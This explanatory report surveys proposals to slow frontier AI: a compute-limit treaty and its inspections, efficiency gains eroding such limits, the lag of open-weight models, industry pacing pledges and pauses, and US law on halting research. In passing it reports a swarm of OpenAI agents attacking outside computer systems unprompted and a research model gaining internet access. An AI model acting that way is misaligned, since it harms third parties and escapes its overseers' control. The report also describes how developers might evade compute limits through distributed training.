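The treaty measures hardware in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. At the low precision that suits AI training, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps half that. At that lower rate, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach a total of 10²² in about a week. Scher and colleagues based their rules on these numbers.

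| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal | More than two years |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered building that inspectors can visit. Smaller groups could stay where they are, because breaking the main limit with one would take more than two years. The weak point is a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models, which 16 H100s could reach in about ten weeks without being inspected.

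The main limit is deliberately lower than the amount of compute companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They chose a low figure because algorithms keep improving, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

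Governments would first have to find the chips, using sales records, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblower reports. Each country would have 120 days to register its large groups of chips and move them into declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any. The United States and China would run the system together, and each could veto its decisions.

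A site with 100,000 chips is hard to miss, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. So the treaty would prohibit secret groups of chips much smaller than anyone can reliably detect. They accept this gap because a small group of chips can't do much damage at current levels of efficiency, but that argument gets weaker as efficiency improves.

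Inspectors would need to know how chips are being used as well as where they are, because the treaty would allow people to keep running existing models, and the same chips can train new ones. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated each technique by how close it was to practical use. Inspections and shipment tracking were ready, but hardware that reports its own location or restricts its own use had not reached a working prototype. Scher and colleagues expected secure versions to take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need constant physical access, or countries would have to switch chips off and lose the benefits of the models they already have.

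START I, a 1991 arms treaty, is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, and American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits within a few years of the treaty taking effect in 1994. But AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a chip can change tasks in a moment between visits and people can copy a model onto a hard disk.

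The treaty would also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's technological lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and giving governments powers they could abuse. They answer that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power far more. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Scher and colleagues also concede that no major government is ready to sign, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

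### How the limit would wear away

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ operations today, which is two years' work for 16 H100s. If the requirement falls threefold each year, then a year from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months, and a year later in under three months. If it falls sixtyfold, they could do it in 12 days a year from now.

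Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. A jump like that could make a limit obsolete before anyone had time to lower it.

The treaty would therefore ban some research as well. It would publish a list of approved training methods, and investigators would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to improve frontier models. Governments would be in much the same position as Szilard in 1939, trying to stop an idea from spreading among researchers. The research ban would be harder to enforce than a rule about chips, because researchers can have ideas anywhere.

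Recent evidence suggests that training is improving faster, at least at one company. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

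The speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and two broader measures of ability show no matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure therefore doesn't show that AI in general is improving that much faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the jump came about because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is partly a company catching up, and the rate should slow again.

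Some researchers would use the loss itself as the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on levels they won't pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers this a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would also be harder to police than one on compute, because an inspector can count chips but would need the developer's cooperation to measure a model's loss.

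AI may now be speeding up the research that erodes these limits. Anthropic told investors that AI might "imminently" double the company's normal rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation of the company that this had already happened. At double speed, algorithms that used to become three times as efficient each year would become nine times as efficient each year. Restrictions on human researchers would also matter less if AI systems could do the research.

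This complicates the MIRI plan, which depends on acting before anyone trains a model that can substantially help build dangerous successors. If such models already exist, inspectors would have to control how people run them as well as how people train new ones. Controlling chips would still help somewhat, because running thousands of copies as AI researchers at once takes a lot of hardware, but it would not help much against someone who needs only one copy.

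A developer might also avoid the limit by spreading a training run over many small sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million and, if perfectly connected over the internet, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The run would take longer in practice because internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre, but AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the data that sites must exchange. The treaty would count linked chips as a single group, which would make the practice illegal but no easier to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unregistered groups, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but admits that a skilled evader might get past the providers.

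### Open-weight models and the race to catch up

Limits on training can't do much about models that people already have. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from running these models, so they would restrict only further training on a large scale.

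Publishing a model is especially hard to undo because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Even if a developer keeps a model private and later deletes it, there is no known way to prove to a rival government that no copy survives.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a good measure of how long a dangerous ability would stay limited to a few developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by finding the first closed model that matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

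Other measures mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Public scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers train them on similar questions. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the true gap is probably longer.

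These figures give a rough idea of how much warning a government would get. If a closed model showed that it could break into water utilities, officials might have about half a year before anyone could download an equally capable model. They could use that time to secure the utilities or to stop the publication of similar models. There is little sign yet that the United States would stop publication. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

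In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Raschka's comparison suggests closer to three months, at least for public models. However, followers might slow down without a leader to learn from. A pause of a few months is long enough for urgent repairs, but far too short for the decades of safety research that MIRI has in mind.

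Governments could reverse some of these changes later. A country that refuses inspections today can accept them next year, and engineers can improve a monitoring system that somebody has learned to fool. It would be difficult to gather up chips that have spread around the world, and Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse a discovery about algorithms or the release of a dangerous model. Since nobody knows in advance which discovery or release will be decisive, he recommends preparing now, even if a halt never proves necessary. Governments could register large groups of chips, encourage small customers to rent computing time instead of buying hardware, and require new chips to report their location. Manufacturers would ideally build in location reporting at the factory, so each year of delay adds another year's chips that inspectors would have to track down by other means.

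## What have the attempts to slow AI achieved?

People have tried to slow AI through open letters, voluntary pauses by companies and a promise signed at the White House. Registers of chips and limits on training exist only as proposals. In 2023 the demand for a slowdown came mostly from outside the leading AI companies, but by September 2026 the heads of those companies were calling for one too. The delays they have announced range from 11 days to at least six weeks, and no law requires any of them.

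### Two calls for a halt

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

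No leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter. Before the six months were over, Google had announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still thinks the request made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling later ones. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the six months to start registering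 chips or designing inspections, neither of which required a more powerful model.

In October 2025 the same institute organised the call to prohibit superintelligence. Its signers included Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Obama. This request had no end date. It also left companies free to keep training ordinary models, which made it easier to support. But it was harder to apply, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. No government with a leading AI company has adopted it.

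Neither appeal seems to have caused any delay. They may have made it easier for people inside the industry to make similar appeals later, but the industry's own accidents seem to have influenced those people more.

### A letter from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

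The employees asked for much less than the campaigners of 2023 had. They wanted the means to slow down if the technology began to outrun the people building it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But the signers included people who would have to carry out any slowdown. In 1939 Joliot discounted the pact on fission partly because he thought only two refugees were behind it, whereas this letter clearly had wider support. A company willing to stop if its rivals do has some reason to trust them more when their chief scientists sign the same letter.

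The letter left "pacing" vague. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines it in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified level of capability, in one country or internationally. The group had earlier published a plan that began with an international agreement, but it now suggested that starting with American rules might be better.

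### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, in the essay that dismissed the 2023 pause. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps:

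1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, permanently, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators matter most because nobody would trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei acknowledged that limits agreed between companies are legally awkward, and chatbot subscribers have since sued over the companies' public support for slowing down.

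Altman replied in a post that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Within a day, the leaders of Google and xAI had agreed too, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a former US Treasury official, still thought a slowdown might be unlikely. He compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

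The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating even when it knows the other will cooperate, so assurances are useless without penalties. But if the companies mean what they say, each would rather slow down as long as the others do, and good evidence that the others are slowing down might be enough. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies mean it, and companies that would cheat anyway would also have welcomed the essay.

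### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had stopped some of its work by then. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

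These were moratoriums in the strict sense, because the company stopped specified work, dealt with a problem and resumed. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That pause is a counterexample to the claim that a leading company can never stop alone, but a small one, because it lasted 11 days and leaders are usually months ahead of their followers.

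The pause was also narrow. On September 29, while it was still in force, OpenAI unveiled many new products at its developer conference, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models attacked other people's computers. If so, OpenAI paused after the damage was done, although its own staff had given it a chance to act earlier.

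### The White House accord

That day Trump also hosted the heads of the leading companies in Washington and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The other signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.

The text runs to one page, plus a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

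- Internal controls watch what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

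The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The reported text doesn't limit how fast they may improve their models, so the accord is a promise about supervision and does not by itself slow AI development.

The accord is not legally binding in any ordinary sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. American regulators can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Such a case would be difficult with wording this general, and the vice president was celebrating a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White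 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord did increase the number of companies that have promised outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised them, and Google, Meta and xAI have now joined. But a company can apparently choose its own auditor, and the reported text doesn't require the auditor to publish anything. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu took Sacks to be declaring the job done.

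### The proposals of November 30

Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. The law would require outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the use of new models to build their successors, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

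Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The start moved from November to January, mainly so the company could protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

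OpenAI made no comparable commitment to wait. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that humanity should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, another way of expressing the loss that Pachocki had proposed as a limit. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

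As Constantin pointed out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That's a little harsh, because the post does give a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. But the companies would have to agree on how to apply the test, and each now decides for itself.

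### How a waiting period would work

Amodei's most concrete idea for slowing AI is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Evaluators and safety researchers could still study the model in the meantime. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version for each of its models that advances the frontier.

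Having to wait before using a new model delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the old model. Suppose that the next model would take 12 months of research without AI, and that the team works three times as fast with the old model and four times as fast with the new one. If the team can use the new model at once, it finishes in three months (12 ÷ 4). If it has to wait two months, it does six months' worth of research with the old model in that time, then the other six months' worth with the new model in a month and a half. That takes 3.5 months in total, so the two-month wait delays the next model by half a month.

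As long as the wait ends before the next model is ready, the delay equals

wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

Here the loss is 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 0.5 months. If the new model had doubled the team's speed, the team would have lost a full month to the same wait. The losses also add up from one generation to the next.

The rule would matter more if AI systems began rapidly improving themselves. Without the wait, a model finished on Monday could be designing its replacement on Tuesday, and that replacement might work even faster. With a 60-day wait, researchers could use only models at least 60 days old, so one week's advances couldn't speed up the next week's research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

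In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
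|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of outcomes. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait stays in place throughout rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment. The 60- to 90-day estimates assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its model in many small steps. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

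The six-week training delay does even less by this measure. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the postponed run will benefit from it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12% less compute to reach the same result. Researchers can also keep improving existing models.

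Still, Anthropic wanted to use the six weeks to improve its security before training, and days of delay don't measure that. A thief can't steal weights that don't exist yet, so a company that improves its security first protects the new model from its first day.

The estimates are a bigger problem for Amodei's larger argument. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, and only if the whole forecast is roughly right. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not add a year or two.

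Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was blunter about the 14 days. He compared the wait to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He supposed, optimistically, that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach the really dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by 84 days at most, and only if all capabilities research stopped during each one.

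### Pause or pace?

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that people would lose enormous benefits during a pause. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, and that a leading company can get the others to follow. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

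The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China that it was serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. In the meantime, Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at particular levels of capability.

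Lifland and Amodei reach different conclusions but agree on many policies. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, likes the waiting period but wants it longer, and thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so in his view a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. If one extra year were enough, Amodei's approach would look much better.

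Neither side has strong evidence about the number of years. Amodei gives surprisingly little argument for his optimism, although his essay depends on it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he defends it. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement. The reason to prepare for the longer estimate is that a pause can end early if the problem turns out to be easy, while a company that discovers after a year that it needed ten can't get the other nine back.

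A pause needs China's cooperation, however, and supporters of pacing can reasonably doubt that China would cooperate. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. This belief is at most a reason to doubt that a pause could last forever.

### Can companies police themselves?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but thinks Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when Amodei made them, and that the company can revise them whenever they hinder it. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said he would delay OpenAI's sale because of safety concerns.

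Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and will not want to have annoyed the people who hire. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, he says, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He expects the arrangement to look less like banking supervision and more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

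This seems right about voluntary evaluators, whom a company can send away. It is weaker against the law Amodei proposed on November 30, which would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models, including Anthropic's. Karpf would presumably reply that Anthropic is still helping to write its own rules, and that it already does much of what the law would force on its competitors. That is true, but a rule can be good even if it helps the company that suggests it. A better test of self-interest is whether Anthropic keeps its promises when they become expensive, which may not have happened yet. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the training delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters.

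Outsiders have verified very little of the slowdown. The public knows about OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay because the companies announced them. Anthropic now has shareholders, and lying to them about its training schedule would be legally risky, which makes its announcement more believable but doesn't confirm it. Embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November, but none of them seems to have published anything yet on whether the company is keeping to the delay. The 14-day wait may not have been tested yet. To verify it, an evaluator would need to see which model each research team was using and for what, which is much easier with an employee's access than from outside.

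Outsiders know far more about the attack by OpenAI's agents, the failure that helped prompt these efforts. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated it and published a detailed report.

### Would slowing down help China?

Amodei, the AI Futures Project and President Trump all worry about losing to China, but they draw different conclusions. Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. In November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On this view, any serious slowdown would help China, which wouldn't slow down in return.

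How much a delay helps China depends on the size of the American lead. Measured against the best Chinese open-weight model, that lead was 93 days in early December. Anthropic's six-week delay is a little under half of that, but it affects only one company's next model, and the rest of the American industry can continue. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every American company, and Lifland expects a delay of 3.5 to 5 months at the later milestone, which is longer than the lead. The objection therefore has some force against the proposed law, but much less against anything a company has done so far.

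The 93-day figure is only a rough guide because it leaves out unreleased models. Amodei would also keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips, to protect the lead while American companies use some of it to work on safety. The controls are consistent with slowing down, because a country with a longer lead can delay for longer without falling behind.

It is also the part of his plan that China is least likely to accept. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, along with technological monopolies and one-sided coercive measures. If democratic countries coordinated first, kept the best chips and then invited China to accept limits, Beijing might see the proposal much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan, as a request to agree to stay behind. The AI Futures Project's plan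 tries to address this by having the United States pause before it asks for anything, but American politicians would have to take that risk without knowing how China would respond.

The United States and China have made a small start. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The hotline would let one country warn the other about an accident, but it does not commit either to train AI more slowly. Within days of signing the accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

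## Does the law allow research to be halted?

A government that orders researchers to stop may be breaking the law, and so may companies that agree to slow down together. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific publication as free speech, and scientific freedom is a fundamental right in the European Union. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, even well-intentioned ones. These laws allow some restraint, but limits on funding or equipment are much easier to defend in court than limits on publication.

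### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech or publication before it happens. American courts dislike such orders even more than punishment afterwards, partly because the public never gets to judge what the government suppressed.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people from disclosing data on the design of atomic weapons if they have reason to believe doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign country. The Act covers "all data" on the subject, so it can apply to someone who has never seen a secret document.

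Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since people don't build hydrogen bombs at home, but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches. He answered the argument that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway by saying that sometimes "time itself may be very important". He gave an example from the 1930s, when French physicists left an important step out of their equation for a chain reaction and nobody noticed for about a year.

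Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could repair later, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This reasoning could justify suppressing almost anything, as long as somebody predicts a terrible enough disaster. Warren tried to limit it by contrasting his case with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He pointed out that those papers described old events, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that no specific law had forbidden their publication.

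The restraint lasted about six months. Other newspapers then published similar information and the government dropped the case, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine ran Morland's article as its cover story that November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his opinion is a weak precedent for either side.

The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that recombinant DNA might one day reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published" while raising questions that the public needed to discuss.

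### Encryption

The government had a longer fight over cryptography, the science of secret codes. In the late 1970s academics published methods that let two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had faced little competition. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members' papers might violate arms export rules. The next year, officials ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep secret an encryption device he was trying to patent, but withdrew the order after protests.

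The NSA next tried persuasion. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. One member of the group, Davida, dissented. Breit's committee had controlled fission papers in 1940 because the journals agreed to follow its advice, whereas this scheme depended on each author. Papers could also leak. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, after the NSA objected, but somebody gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

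Export controls on encryption were compulsory. The US government classified encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. American companies therefore sold weaker versions to foreigners, often with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by having idle computers try them. The controls probably did slow the spread of strong encryption, but they also left honest customers exposed to thieves. Because the controls exempted printed matter, supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, printed its source code (the instructions that programmers write and read) in books, shipped the books abroad and scanned them.

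Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge agreed that source code is speech. The government moved most encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, but still required licences.

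In May 1999 a panel of three appeals judges ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. They held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. But that September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules to let people post most encryption source code as long as they notified officials. The case later ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

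The *Bernstein* opinion, which people often cite to show that code is speech, was withdrawn and sets no precedent. *Junger v. Daley*, which another appeals court decided in April 2000, is better authority. That court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the export rules went too far.

### Are model weights speech?

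A paper that explains a new way to train AI has about as much legal protection as Morland's article, and probably more, because AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Even if Congress passed one, the government would still have to persuade a court that a particular paper would cause grave and immediate harm, and few papers on algorithms would meet that test.

The weights of a trained model are much harder to classify. People who think the First Amendment protects weights can argue that they are information, that researchers publish them to share and test ideas, and that requiring a licence to release them would give officials the same power over science that Bernstein objected to. On the other side, nobody writes the weights or can learn much by reading them, and their main purpose is to make a computer do something. The judges who ruled for Bernstein stressed that much software is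 not expressive, and relied on the fact that programmers read source code.

A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), suggests a compromise. An appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. In such cases the government must show a substantial interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule against releasing the weights of models that can help make biological weapons might pass this test, but a ban on all open-weight models probably would not. These are only informed guesses, because the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on model weights.

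The government has come close to testing whether the law allows it to halt research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

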